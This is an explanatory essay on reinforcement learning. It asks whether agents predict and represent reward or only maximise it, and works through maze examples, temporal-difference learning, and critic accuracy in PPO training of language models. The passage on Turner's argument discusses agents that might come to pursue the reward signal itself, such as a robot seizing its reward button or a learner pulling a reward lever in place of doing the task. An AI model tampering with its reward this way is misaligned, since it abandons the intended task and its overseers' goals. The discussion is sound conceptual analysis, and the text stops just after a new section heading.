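# Do reinforcement learning agents predict and represent, or only maximise reward?

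## Reinforcement learning agents and the dispute over how to describe them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical scores called rewards, and changes so that its later actions tend to bring more reward. Unlike in supervised learning, the system is not given the right answers. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play Atari games, chess and Go, and now use it to adjust large language models. Psychologists and neuroscientists use the same mathematics to model how animals learn.

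Many researchers say that an agent (the system that acts) predicts how much reward it will receive, holds beliefs about what its actions will do, and represents its surroundings. Critics reply that these descriptions add nothing. They see the agent as a controller, like a very elaborate thermostat. They say that training has tuned the link from inputs to outputs so that reward accumulates, and that "it predicts reward" is a grander way to say "it maximises reward". Who is right depends partly on what particular agents have inside them. It also depends on what "maximises reward" means, because people use that phrase for at least three different claims.

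### The basic vocabulary

At each time step, the environment is in some state, the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, describes the environment by the probabilities p(s′, r | s, a), the chance of next state s′ and reward r given state s and action a. The notation relies on the Markov assumption, that the next state and reward depend on nothing earlier than the current state and action. Researchers call an environment that satisfies this assumption a Markov decision process. The agent's policy, π(a | s), is a stored rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in each state.

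What designers want to raise is the expected return. A return is the sum of the rewards from some moment on, with later ones discounted:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ usually lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 1 if it comes immediately, 0.9 if it comes one step later, and 0.81 if it comes two steps later. Jensen offers three interpretations of discounting. The agent may care less about distant rewards. There may be a fixed chance, 1 − γ, that the episode ends at each step, so that later rewards may never arrive. Or discounting may just make learning less noisy, which would fit the usual practice of scoring agents without it after training. The agent's calculations are the same under all three interpretations, so people can agree on the arithmetic and still disagree about what γ represents.

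A value estimate is a stored number for the expected return, either from a state (V) or from an action taken in a state (Q). An agent with Q estimates can act by choosing the action with the highest estimate. Policy gradient methods instead train a neural network, the policy, to output action probabilities directly, and this network need not contain any value estimate. Many of these systems also have a critic, which learns value estimates used to train the policy. Engineers can remove the critic after training without changing how the policy acts.

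Agents also differ in whether they have a model. OpenAI's teaching page *Kinds of RL Algorithms* defines a model of the environment as a function that predicts state transitions and rewards. An agent is model-based if it has an explicit component that gives the next state for each state and action, and model-free otherwise. The word "explicit" matters because a network designed without a model might still learn something that functions as one. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) write in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that the field struggles to define even this familiar distinction precisely.

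### Four agents in one maze

Consider a maze with one real choice in it. From the start, S, going left leads to room L and then to box X, which pays a reward of 1. Going right leads to room R and then to box Y, which pays 0.5. Inside either room the only move is forward. The reward arrives when the agent reaches the box, and the run ends there. With a discount of 0.9,

Q(S, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

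Q(S, right) = 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

so left is better. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook has a rat in a similar maze. As *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?*, an online essay, recounts the example, the rat can either learn action values from experience or learn a model of the maze and work from that. Agents can go left in other ways too, and the table sets out four.

| Agent | What it stores | How it comes to go left |
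|---|---|---|
| Reflex table | In S, left; in L, forward; in R, forward | Looks up the entry for S |
| Q-learner | Q(S, left) = 0.9; Q(S, right) = 0.45; Q(L, forward) = 1; Q(R, forward) = 0.5 | Takes the action with the larger number |
| Successor agent | Discounted future visits after left: L 1, X 0.9. After right: R 1, Y 0.9. Rewards: X 1, Y 0.5 | Multiplies visits by rewards, adds them up and compares the totals |
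| Planner | Left from S gives L; right from S gives R; forward from L gives X; forward from R gives Y. Rewards: X 1, Y 0.5 | Follows each path to its box, discounts the reward and compares |

Inspecting the reflex table would not reveal whether a programmer typed it in or a learning process produced it and then stopped.

The Q-learner starts with arbitrary numbers. After each move, it shifts the entry for that move towards the reward plus the discounted highest entry for the next state. This is a form of temporal-difference learning. If the Q-learner keeps trying both directions, its entries settle at the figures above over many runs, but none of them records that going left leads to L.

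The successor agent keeps what the literature calls a successor representation. Jensen defines it, for any two states, as the discounted expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s and follows a given policy:

M(s, s′) = Σₜ γᵗ p(sₜ = s′ | s₀ = s)

If r is the list of average rewards for each state, the values of all the states are the product Mr. Jensen has a row for each state, whereas the maze agent has a row for each action at S and starts counting from the room that the action leads to, so it does not need a separate record of where actions lead. The design is between model-free and model-based. It has information on where the agent will end up, but only under one way of behaving, and it cannot retrace the route step by step.

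Of the four, only the planner is model-based in the strict sense. It stores no value estimates. It computes the values 0.9 and 0.45 afresh at each decision and could erase them immediately afterwards.

An outside observer sees all four agents go left. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* describes the same situation in a game, where a program that plans and a program with a giant lookup table make exactly the same moves, though intuitively only the planner is goal-driven. The designs do differ in the resources they need. When Jensen ran simulated agents on a small grid with a cliff, a model-based agent needed less experience than a Q-learner to find a good policy, but much more computing time per episode. The four agents also behave differently in revaluation tests, where an experimenter changes the reward in a box after training has ended.

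### The learner and the thing it leaves behind

The word "agent" is also ambiguous. It can mean the whole learning process, in which experience keeps changing the stored numbers, or the trained system that results. Reward is a term in the update rule during learning, but the reward signal no longer enters any computation in the trained system. A Q-learner whose table is frozen will keep turning left even if the reward signal is disconnected. Even a frozen planner consults only a stored list of the reward for each box.

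Alex Turner, in *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents*, recommends calling the trained system a "policy" instead of an "agent". A reader's reply to the essay accepts the point but argues that Turner takes it too far. It defines an agent as a system that can learn models of its environment, use them to plan towards a goal, and execute the plans. The learning algorithm, including training, fits this definition much better than the policy does. Abel and colleagues think the problem affects the whole field. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but none of an agent. They argue that Q-learning is one example of what could go on inside an agent, not a general account of what agents are. It is therefore unclear what "the agent" refers to in the claim that "the agent maximises reward".

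### Where the rival vocabularies come from

Edward Thorndike's law of effect dates from 1911. As quoted in *History of Reinforcement learning (IRL part-2)* (2020), it says that a response that brings an animal satisfaction becomes "more firmly connected with the situation" and so more likely to recur there, while discomfort weakens the connection. The law requires a situation, a response and a bond of some strength between them, but not that the animal expect anything. Behaviourist psychologists left out expectations on principle, and the reflex table is roughly what one of them would draw for the maze.

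In control engineering, dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, finds the best policy for a Markov decision process by computing the value of each state. Engineers use the value function to derive a controller, and they do not need to ask whether the controller expects anything.

In the 1990s, neuroscientists found what looked like the same quantities in the brain. Wolfram Schultz and colleagues reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons in the midbrains of animals working for juice fire at a rate that reflects the gap between expected and actual value, much as one term in the temporal-difference algorithm does. Jensen calls the resulting theory, that dopamine signals a reward prediction error, well established, but notes that recent experiments have challenged its simple form. After 1997 it was natural to say that neurons encode value and that brains predict reward.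 Terms that engineers had used for bookkeeping were now taken to describe what cells represent, though the algebra had not changed. Enactivist philosophers, who deny that basic cognition involves representations, reject this step.

### Three claims in "it maximises reward"

The critics' claim that an agent maximises reward is also ambiguous. It may be a *training claim*, that a learning process adjusted the agent to raise its expected return. It may be a *performance claim*, that the agent's behaviour earns close to the largest return available. Or it may be a *goal claim*, that the agent has reward as its goal and steers towards reward itself rather than the things that usually accompany it.

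Being trained to maximise reward is different from earning the maximum. A reflex table that a programmer wrote by hand earns the maximum in the maze without any training. A Q-learner trained to maximise return can earn only half the maximum if its entries all start at zero and it always picks the larger number. If it happens to go right on its first two runs, its entry for right rises above zero while its entry for left stays at zero, so it keeps going right and never reaches box X. Jensen finds the same effect on a larger grid, with one goal worth 20 and another worth 50. Agents that sometimes move at random can have a better chance of finding the goal worth 50, while agents that never do may get stuck at the other.

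The goal claim needs a different test, because reward and box X always arrive together in the maze. Turner's long-debated essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) suggests one. It counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if the agent gets lots of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward, even if it contains no explicit representation of reward.

In the maze, this test adds a lever at S that sends a reward of 1 and ends the run without opening any box, and it disconnects box X from the reward signal. The reflex table still goes left, and so does the Q-learner if its training has stopped. If the Q-learner is still learning and occasionally tries the lever, its entry for the lever climbs to 1, its entry for left sinks to 0, and it ends up choosing the lever. The planner goes left while it has its old tables, but once an experimenter gives it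 correct new ones, it pulls the lever without practice.

Textbook language blurs the distinction between the claims. In a passage that Abel and colleagues quote, Sutton and Barto explain that an agent need not achieve maximum reward, but is "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives". This gives up the performance claim, but "trying" suggests the goal claim, while the mathematics of learning supports only the training claim.

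People also confuse this dispute with the reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The hypothesis concerns which goals a designer can express in a reward function, not what a trained system pursues. It is also not trivially true. Abel and colleagues report an analysis by Michael Bowling and colleagues, who treat goals as preferences over outcomes and ask when a reward function that depends only on the current state and action can reproduce the preference ordering. It can do so if and only if the preferences satisfy the four axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory and a fifth, γ-temporal indifference, which constrains how delay affects preferences. One of the four, completeness, requires either a preference or indifference between any two outcomes, so somebody who thinks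 that justice and happiness are incomparable has a purpose that no scalar reward captures. Another, independence, excludes some common attitudes to risk. One can reject the reward hypothesis on these grounds and still accept that a particular agent maximises reward in every sense of the phrase.

### Turner's argument and the replies to it

Turner's main contention is that the training claim does not imply the goal claim. It helps to look at what reward does in policy gradient training. In REINFORCE, an early and simple algorithm of this kind, the network's parameters change after an action by an amount proportional to

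R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the return that followed, and the gradient ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change that makes action a more probable in state s. A large return makes the action likelier in similar situations. Nothing in the formula puts a thought about R into the network.

Turner imagines a trainer who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the act, such as those for recognising and grasping rubbish. Suppose the robot later becomes able to work out what the button does. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because past training has not strengthened any computations directed at buttons. A robot that already pursues tidy rooms also has a reason to leave the button alone, since pressing it would train the robot to pursue something else.

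Turner argues that training selects for whatever goes along with reward just as strongly as it selects for reward itself. If the goal in a training environment is the only red object, every update that favours reward equally favours reaching red objects. Evolution likewise selected for inclusive genetic fitness but did not produce animals that pursue it.

This shows that the inference fails, but not that the goal claim is false. Turner claims more than the argument supports when he writes that deep reinforcement learning agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". He later allows that some algorithm might well train agents that do.

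Q-learning provably converges to the optimal policy in the limit of tiny learning rates and unlimited sampling of every state and action. These conditions are fairly realistic in the maze with the lever, and the resulting agent meets Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. Turner replies that they cannot be met in the real world, where an agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. Similarly, people do not become addicted to a drug they never try, however rewarding it might be. Inferring an agent's goal from its training therefore seems sound for small tables and exhaustive exploration, but unsafe where exploration is partial, as it is in nearly every system that anyone worries about.

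Most of the criticism concerns agents that plan. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the LessWrong forum, records that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's thesis and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. In an answer, Seth Herd distinguishes habitual agents, which past reward has shaped, from agents that predict the outcomes of their actions and choose those that bring reward. He argues that Turner's case covers only habitual agents. Turner had already conceded much of this. A note added to the essay in September 2023 says that it addresses model-free policy gradient methods, such as REINFORCE and its later, widely used relative PPO. Turner also grants in the essay that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over all computable environments, is explicitly a reward maximiser, but maintains that the key lessons apply to model-based agents in general.

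The maze planner ranks its options by reward, and in the lever test it needed only correct tables. But it searches over the entries in its list, which are a record or an estimate of reward. The distinction between these entries and reward makes no practical difference when the list is exact, as when programmers write the rules for winning into a game. Large planners, however, seldom search to the end. Jensen describes the common practice of stopping at a fixed depth and using stored value estimates for the rest. Such an agent chooses actions that lead to high estimates, which training has fitted to past reward. The deeper it searches, the less it relies on these estimates. One can say that it pursues reward imperfectly or that it pursues something that closely resembles reward, and its ordinary behaviour will not show which description is right.

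Humans are a difficult case for Herd because they plan, yet some die for one another, and they usually say they would refuse Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its user a simulated life of maximally rewarding experiences. Herd argues that people do optimise for reward but do it badly, because they imagine the suffering of the family left behind so vividly that it outweighs everything else. This may be right, but if every refusal of reward reflects a stronger prediction of reward somewhere else, it is hard to see what choice would count against the theory, and Herd admits that the answer rests on theory rather than experiment. In philosophy slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx argues that standard reinforcement learning assumes one signal plays two roles, but that these roles are separate in natural agents, where biological reward serves as evidence about some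 further, hidden quantity. If this is right, an animal could learn from reward all its life without having reward as its goal.

Turner's essay left open whether its argument applies to language models. The argument relies on the premise that an agent has no computations directed at reward when reinforcement learning begins, so training has none to strengthen. But developers first train a language model on vast amounts of text, some of which is about rewards and machines that pursue them. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet tried to analyse this case. This gap in the argument is not evidence that language models pursue reward, but it weakens one of the main reasons for thinking that they would not.

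Critics who say that "the agent predicts its return" means no more than "the agent maximises reward" therefore need to specify what they mean by the second phrase. As a training claim, it describes the agent's history, which a reflex table and a Q-learner can share. As a performance claim, it is true of all four agents in the maze, including the one that contains no numbers that could count as predictions. As a goal claim, it replaces one mental-sounding attribution with another, and the critics will need something like the lever test to support it.

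## When an internal state counts as a prediction

The Q-learner stores 0.9 for going left from S, while the reflex table stores only "left". It seems more natural to call the 0.9 a prediction, but "prediction" has at least three senses, and the reflex table qualifies under one of them.

One variable predicts another in the weakest sense if the two are correlated, which requires no model. A system predicts in a stronger sense if it forms hypotheses about hidden causes and uses them to work out what it will observe next. In 2013 Michael Anderson and Tony Chemero objected that Andy Clark's theory of brains as prediction machines conflates these two senses. Their example was binocular rivalry. If one eye sees a face and the other a house, people experience the two images alternately. Clark attributed this to the brain's knowledge that a face and a house cannot occupy the same place. Anderson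 and Chemero answered that inhibition between two normally correlated signals might produce the same effect, and that striped gratings at right angles also alternate, though people have no special knowledge about gratings.

If correlation is enough for prediction, the reflex table predicts too, since a reward of 1 reliably follows its output "left". A much stricter standard requires simulating the future. The planner does this when it simulates L and then X before the agent moves, which is closer to what Anderson and Chemero meant by their richer sense of prediction.

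A value estimate fits neither description. The Q-learner has no hypotheses about causes and no record that L follows S. But its estimate of 0.9 has a correctness condition, meaning that something would have to be true for it to be accurate. The estimate can therefore be wrong, whereas a correlation can only be weak or strong.

Four tests help to identify whether an internal state is an estimate. First, it must have a target, the quantity or event it estimates. Second, the facts about the target must determine what the state's value should be. Third, when evidence about the target conflicts with the state, some process must move the state towards the evidence. Fourth, something else the system does must depend on the state's value. To be a prediction rather than a measurement, the estimate must also be about the future or about what would happen under some condition.

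An observer can invent a target for almost anything, so whether an internal state counts as a prediction depends largely on how it is corrected. If a learning rule keeps adjusting a number until it matches the expected return, and then on average leaves it unchanged, the rule itself makes expected return the target. A frozen Q-learner no longer corrects its values, but it seems reasonable to count the corrections made before the freeze, since a printed tide table still predicts tides although it is no longer corrected.

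### Temporal-difference learning, step by step

Suppose that all the estimates in the maze start at 0 and the agent goes left every time. Room L allows only one move, so a single number, V(L), covers it. After each move the agent computes the temporal-difference error:

δ = reward + 0.9 × (estimate for the next state) − (estimate for the move just made)

It then adds half of δ to the old estimate. The designer chooses this fraction, called the step size. When a run ends, the estimate for the next state is 0.

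| Run | Error on entering L | New Q(S, left) | Error on reaching X | New V(L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.338 | 0.619 | 0.125 | 0.938 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |

On the first run, entering L changes nothing because the reward and V(L) are both 0. The box then gives a reward of 1, so V(L) rises from 0 to 0.5. On the second run, entering L still gives no reward, but the error is now 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, so Q(S, left) rises to 0.225. The error at the box is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which raises V(L) to 0.75.

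The error is different from the reward. Entering L gives a reward of 0 on every run, but the error goes from 0 to 0.45 and eventually back to 0. Box X gives a reward of 1 on every run, but the error shrinks to 0. Dopamine neurons attracted so much interest because their firing follows a similar pattern. If an experimenter disconnects box X after training, the agent receives 0 there and the error is −1, which lowers V(L) to 0.5. Q(S, left) is now too high, but it stays at 0.9 until the agent next enters L, when an error of 0.45 − 0.9 lowers it to 0.675.

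The agent corrects Q(S, left) indirectly, by comparing it only with another estimate and never with an actual return. Researchers call this bootstrapping. On the second run, the estimate it was compared with was itself wrong. Bootstrapping works in the maze because the agent checks the last estimate in the chain, V(L), against a real reward, and accuracy spreads backwards from there.

A Q-value estimates the return the agent would get if it took this action now and the best-rated action at every later step. It is not a forecast of what the agent will do, since the trained agent has an entry of 0.45 for going right and may never go right again. Suppose that room L also had a trapdoor that ends the run with no reward, and that the agent, which sometimes explores at random, opened it one time in ten. The average return from going left would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Q-learning would still settle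 on 0.9, because its rule uses the highest entry for the next state, whichever move the agent then makes. The difference between 0.9 and 0.81 would not be an error in the Q-value, because the Q-value does not estimate the agent's average return.

### Q-values, logits and idle magnitudes

A policy network also computes a number for each action. Researchers call these scores logits, and the network turns them into probabilities. With logits a for left and b for right,

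π(left | S) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

If the logits a and b are 2 and 0, the agent goes left with probability 0.88. Adding 10 to both multiplies every term in the softmax by e¹⁰, which cancels, so the probability is still 0.88. REINFORCE's later updates also stay the same, because they depend on the logits only through the probabilities.

Adding 10 to both Q-values gives 10.9 and 10.45. A greedy agent, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value, still goes left. But both values are now false, because no route from S has a return above 0.9. Shifting the logits does not make them less accurate, because they were not estimates of anything. The gap between them determines how much more likely the policy is to go left than right, so it cannot be wrong about the policy's behaviour.

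Logits can be part of a prediction when a language model is first trained on text. Developers adjust the model to give a high probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that actually comes next, so the probabilities have a target, and training corrects them when they miss it. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the same outputs according to reward, and the more it does so, the less they reflect what comes next in any actual text.

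A sceptic could object that only the ranking of the Q-values matters, because adding 10 to both leaves the agent's choice unchanged, and that a ranking of actions is little more than a policy. This is correct for a frozen, greedy Q-learner. The magnitudes of its Q-values can still be right or wrong, but the agent no longer uses them.

The objection fails while the agent is still learning, because the false magnitudes then reduce the reward it gets. On its next run to the left, the shifted agent has an error of 0.9 − 10.9 = −10, which, with a step size of 0.5, cuts the entry for left to 5.9. The entry for right, at 10.45, is now larger, so the agent goes right, and the same correction cuts that entry to 5.45. Counting from that run to the left, the agent goes right on five of the first eleven runs before it settles on left for good.

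The size of a later state's value estimate also affects earlier choices. Suppose that S had a side door that gives an immediate reward of 0.6. With accurate estimates, left is worth 0.9, so the agent goes left. If V(L) were stuck at 0.6 instead of 1, Q(S, left) would settle at 0.54 and the agent would take the side door. L has only one move, so V(L) does not help to rank actions there and affects the agent's behaviour only through its size.

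### Thermostats and PID controllers

Richard Kennaway argues from devices such as the room thermostat that control requires no model, no knowledge of disturbances and no predictions. A thermostat turns the heating on when the temperature falls below one threshold and off when it rises above another, with no information about whether the sun is shining through the window. A simple cruise control opens the throttle in proportion to the gap between the set speed and the actual speed, without sensing the gradient or the wind. The designer needs a model, if only to connect the switch the right way round, but the finished device works without one. Kennaway's simulated six-legged robot runs on 44 such proportional controllers. It has no information about the terrain ahead, but people who watch it go round a hill to reach food tend to think it planned the route.

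The clearest evidence for his view is what happens when control fails. If it is hotter outside than the set temperature, the thermostat cannot keep the room cool, but it goes on applying the same rule. The failure changes nothing inside the thermostat, whereas a missing reward changes a number stored in the Q-learner.

Several commenters replied that such controllers have implicit models. One suggested that a controller models its environment if and only if there is mutual information between the two, so that knowing the controller's state allows a shorter description of the environment. This is the correlation sense again, and it is broad enough to count a puddle as a model of the rain, since the puddle's size correlates with how much rain fell.

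Another commenter made a better argument, based on a mathematical equivalence. In problems with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, the best possible controller can be a simple linear one. A Bayesian controller, which explicitly maintains probabilities for the state of the world, could do no better, and the internal state of either controller can be translated into that of the other. The commenter argued that if the Bayesian controller predicts, the linear one does too. One example was a proportional controller tracking a steadily rising set point, which lags behind by a constant amount, as though it predicted that the set point would stop rising.

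But the same commenter conceded that one linear controller can be optimal for several different problems. We have to assume what it is tracking and what it is minimising before we can say what it implicitly expects of the disturbances. So the device alone does not determine what its predictions are or when they would be wrong. This seems to me to rule out predictions in the thermostat's rule, though particular states inside other controllers might still qualify.

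The thermostat's temperature reading comes closer to being a prediction than its rule does. If a candle beside the thermostat warms it by five degrees, the room will be left five degrees too cold. The reading is then wrong as an estimate of room temperature, so it has a target and a correctness condition, and the switch uses it. But it is a measurement of the present, and the thermostat has no way of correcting it. The thermostat reduces the mismatch between the reading and the set temperature by changing the room, whereas temporal-difference learning reduces a mismatch by changing the estimate.

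PID controllers are a harder case. They add up three terms:

output = K_P e + K_I ∫e dt + K_D de/dt

Here e is the present error, the integral is the error accumulated so far, the derivative is how fast the error is changing, and the three constants set the weight of each term. Engineers often describe the derivative term as anticipation. Suppose a car is 4 km/h too slow, the gap is closing by 1 km/h every second, and K_D is three times K_P. The proportional and derivative terms add up to K_P × (4 − 3). A purely proportional controller would give the same output for a gap of 1 km/h, which is what the gap will be in three seconds if the trend continues. But the controller never compares this extrapolated gap with the actual gap three seconds later. Its own action also changes the trend, so the extrapolation could be wrong every time even though the car holds its speed well.

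The integral term comes closer to a prediction. On a steady hill, it grows while the car is too slow and settles when the throttle is just enough to hold the set speed. The stored number then corresponds to that throttle setting. If we take that setting as the number's target, the number has a correctness condition, mismatch corrects it, and the controller's output depends on it, so it arguably passes all four tests. I do not think this counts against the tests, which were not meant to detect minds. Some theorists of active inference make the much larger claim that the whole PID controller is predictive.

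### Predictions of things other than reward

In the integral term, it is hard to separate the estimate from the control. General value functions, which Richard Sutton and several colleagues introduced in 2011, separate them completely. A general value function has the same form as an ordinary one, but a designer may replace the reward with any signal c, let the discount vary from state to state, and specify a policy that need not be the agent's own:

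E[c₁ + γ₁c₂ + γ₁γ₂c₃ + …]

If c is 1 for every move and there is no discounting, the function gives the number of moves left in the run, which is 2 from S. If c is 1 on entering box X and 0 otherwise, with the usual discount of 0.9, the value after going left is 0.9. The successor agent stores this same value for X, so a successor representation is a collection of general value functions. A robot could also learn how soon its bumper would touch a wall if it drove straight on. The temporal-difference rule stays the same, with c in place of reward.

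Predicting these quantities is different from maximising reward. The agent can learn to estimate how many moves remain even if the length of a run does not affect reward, and it does not act to raise or lower that number. If no other part of the agent uses the estimate, the estimate passes the first three tests but fails the test of use. A designer can give it a use by making it an input to the policy.

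### How accurate are learned critics?

An estimate can have a correctness condition and still be wrong. Researchers can measure an estimate's accuracy unusually well in language-model training, because they can restart the policy from any point in an answer. In the common setup for mathematical problems, the state is the question plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the only reward is an undiscounted 1 for a correct final answer. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sets out that the value of a partial answer is then the probability that the policy will complete it correctly. Researchers estimate this probability by having the policy finish the same partial answer many times and calculating the share of correct completions.

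*VinePPO* (2024) reports a test of this kind on a language model with 7 billion parameters, trained with PPO. It uses 256 completions to establish each true value and counts the critic's estimate as correct if it lies within 0.05 of that value. The critic's accuracy started low and rose to only 65%. The critic's errors grew as an answer went on, and for most of training it was near chance at picking the best of five possible next steps.

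Yet the standard measure of a critic's quality looked healthy. Explained variance is the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for:

1 − Var(G − V) / Var(G)

where G is the actual return and V the critic's estimate. A perfect critic in a deterministic setting scores 1, and one that always gives the same number scores 0. In *VinePPO* the critics scored between 0.7 and 0.9.

A critic can get such a score by separating easy questions from hard ones, without detecting which step in an answer went wrong. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern and calls it value flattening. As training continued, the critic became better at distinguishing successful answers from failed ones, but its estimates varied less within each answer, even though the true probability of success could change sharply from one step to the next.

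They trace part of the problem to the training target. Every position in an answer receives the same final outcome, R, as its target, and the average squared error over the T positions splits into two parts:

(1/T) Σ(vₜ − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + (1/T) Σ(vₜ − v̄)²

where vₜ is the estimate at position t and v̄ is the average estimate. The last term penalises any variation within the answer. For a successful answer of two steps, estimates of 0.2 and 0.8 have an average squared error of 0.34, while a flat 0.5 at both steps has 0.25, even if 0.2 and 0.8 were the true probabilities. This does not mean that the ideal critic is flat. Over enough answers that pass through the same partial text, the best estimate is still the true probability. But long partial texts hardly ever recur, so the critic has to generalise from similar ones. Li and colleagues add that neighbouring positions differ by a single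 token and push the critic's parameters in nearly the same direction, which tends to make their estimates alike.

The same researchers found flattening in FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an agent must reach a goal without falling into holes. With the training settings fixed, the critic's estimates became smoother and less accurate as the grid grew. In the language model, training the critic at only three well-separated positions per answer cut its squared error by 36% at the point 30% of the way through the answer, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%.

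Wang and colleagues tested whether critics' estimates even move in the same direction as the measured chance of success. In one answer, the model wrongly wrote that the only solution was x = 0, and the measured chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.036. Across answers to a fixed set of 64 training problems, a standard PPO critic got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last. Some of the measured changes were small and noisy, but in a separate comparison with the policy held fixed, excluding the noisier ones raised a standard critic's accuracy only from 50.5% to 51.2%.

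Wang and colleagues show that, under a fixed policy, each new token should change the estimated log-odds of success by the logarithm of a ratio, the token's probability in answers that will succeed divided by its probability in answers that will fail. If the chance of success is 0.5 and the next token is five times as likely in successful answers as in failed ones, the odds become 5 to 1 and the chance rises to 0.83. They built a critic that adds up such changes, though nothing guarantees that it learns the right ones. In the fixed-policy comparison, it got the direction right 52.7% of the time, better than the standard critic but still poor.

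The critic's estimates are still predictions even when they are inaccurate, because there is something they are supposed to match. Without that target, researchers could not have scored the critic at 45.91%. The policy's logits can't be scored this way, since adding 10 to all of them leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so no particular values are the correct ones.

Training methods differ in how much they depend on the magnitudes of value estimates. *VinePPO* notes that in value-based methods such as Q-learning, ranking actions accurately matters more than estimating their values accurately, whereas PPO depends heavily on the estimates themselves. In the language-model setup, PPO weights each policy update by R − V, the outcome minus the critic's estimate. Subtracting an estimate that depends only on the text so far doesn't change the average direction of the updates, but a bad estimate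 makes them noisier.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, tested the effect of this noise directly by adding random noise to the outputs of a trained critic for FrozenLake, where the average size of a state's value was about 0.5. The policy performed worse as the noise increased, and collapsed when the noise had a standard deviation of 10. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, the critic was less accurate than a constant for roughly the first 150 training steps. Their method uses the average return instead of the critic whenever the critic's explained variance is zero or below. It reached a success rate of 60% in Sokoban, compared with 31% for ordinary PPO. The critic's estimates therefore pass the test of use, since the policy does worse when it relies on bad ones.

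The thought experiment of adding 10 to every Q-value also has a rough counterpart in practice. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a critic that became better at ranking successful attempts above failed ones between training steps 200 and 300, while its scores became worse as estimates of the probability of success. More than half of the scores moved outside the range from 0 to 1, where probabilities have to lie. When a threshold on the scores was used to pick out successes, the share of flagged attempts that had succeeded fell from 80% to 54%.

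Predicting return accurately is also different from earning a lot of reward, and an agent can do either without the other. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes runs of a PPO variant in which the critic's explained variance on the training data was above 0.95 after the policy's reward had collapsed. The critic was fitting the returns of a policy that had become bad. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, ordinary PPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematical tests from 23.1% to 37.5%, although the critic did no better than chance on the direction of change within an answer.

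## Whether learning from reward requires stored values

If agents can learn with value estimates as poor as these, perhaps they do not need them. Psychologists and neuroscientists have mostly assumed that learning from reward requires stored values. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the standard account, in which an agent chooses as the Q-learner does. Many researchers explain habits the same way. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes their view that past rewards have given the habitual action a high stored value, which the animal follows even when the action no longer serves its current needs.

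One attraction of stored values is that they put unlike things on a single scale. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, argues that without such a scale, even the trade-offs between two goods would be too complex to encode. Stored values also deal with delayed reward. In the maze, going left from S brings no immediate reward, so an agent that strengthened only immediately rewarded actions would learn nothing there. *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* describes the same problem in a chain of actions where only the last is rewarded. It proposes that states can become rewarding in themselves, so that value spreads back to the start of the chain, as it did when the Q-learner learned the maze.

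But there is another way to handle delay, which is to wait until the run is over and then strengthen whatever the agent did.

### Strengthening actions directly

Suppose that the agent's policy at S depends only on g, the gap between the logit for left and the logit for right. At the start g is 0, so the agent goes each way half the time. With a step size of 1 and a probability p of going left, the REINFORCE update, R × ∇ log π, comes to

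after going left: g ← g + 2R(1 − p)

after going right: g ← g − 2Rp

At p = 0.5, a run to the left has a return of 0.9 and raises g by 0.9, while a run to the right has a return of 0.45 and lowers g by 0.45. On average g rises by 0.225 per run, so the agent comes to prefer left without storing either return. Its progress is erratic because reward strengthens every action it follows, including the worse one.

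A baseline reduces this noise. The agent subtracts an average or expected return from R before it updates the policy. While it goes each way half the time, its average return is 0.675. A run to the left now counts as 0.9 − 0.675 = 0.225 and raises g by 0.225. A run to the right counts as −0.225, which weakens right and so also raises g by 0.225. The average change is the same as before, but each run now contributes exactly that amount. The average stays the same with any baseline that does not depend on the action, because

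Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = Σ ∇π(a | s) = ∇1 = 0

where the sums run over all the actions. The probabilities must always add up to 1, so a push of equal size for every action cancels out on average.

The baseline also affects how the agent responds when reward drops. Suppose the agent almost always goes left, and box X stops giving reward. Without a baseline, the return of 0 makes the update 0, so the agent learns nothing from the empty box. Its tendency to go left weakens only on the rare runs when it goes right and finds 0.5 in Y. With a baseline near 0.9, that tendency starts to weaken after the first empty box. The policy doesn't use the baseline to choose actions, but an observer could still detect the baseline's influence in the agent's behaviour.

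*Reward-based training of recurrent neural networks for cognitive and value-based tasks* describes a model of this type, in which a separate value network supplies the baseline. The model sometimes learned without the value network, but much less reliably. The value network plays no part in performing the task.

### Two revaluation tests in the maze

Experimenters can test what an agent has stored by changing something beyond S, letting the agent discover the change without starting from S, and then watching what it next chooses at S.

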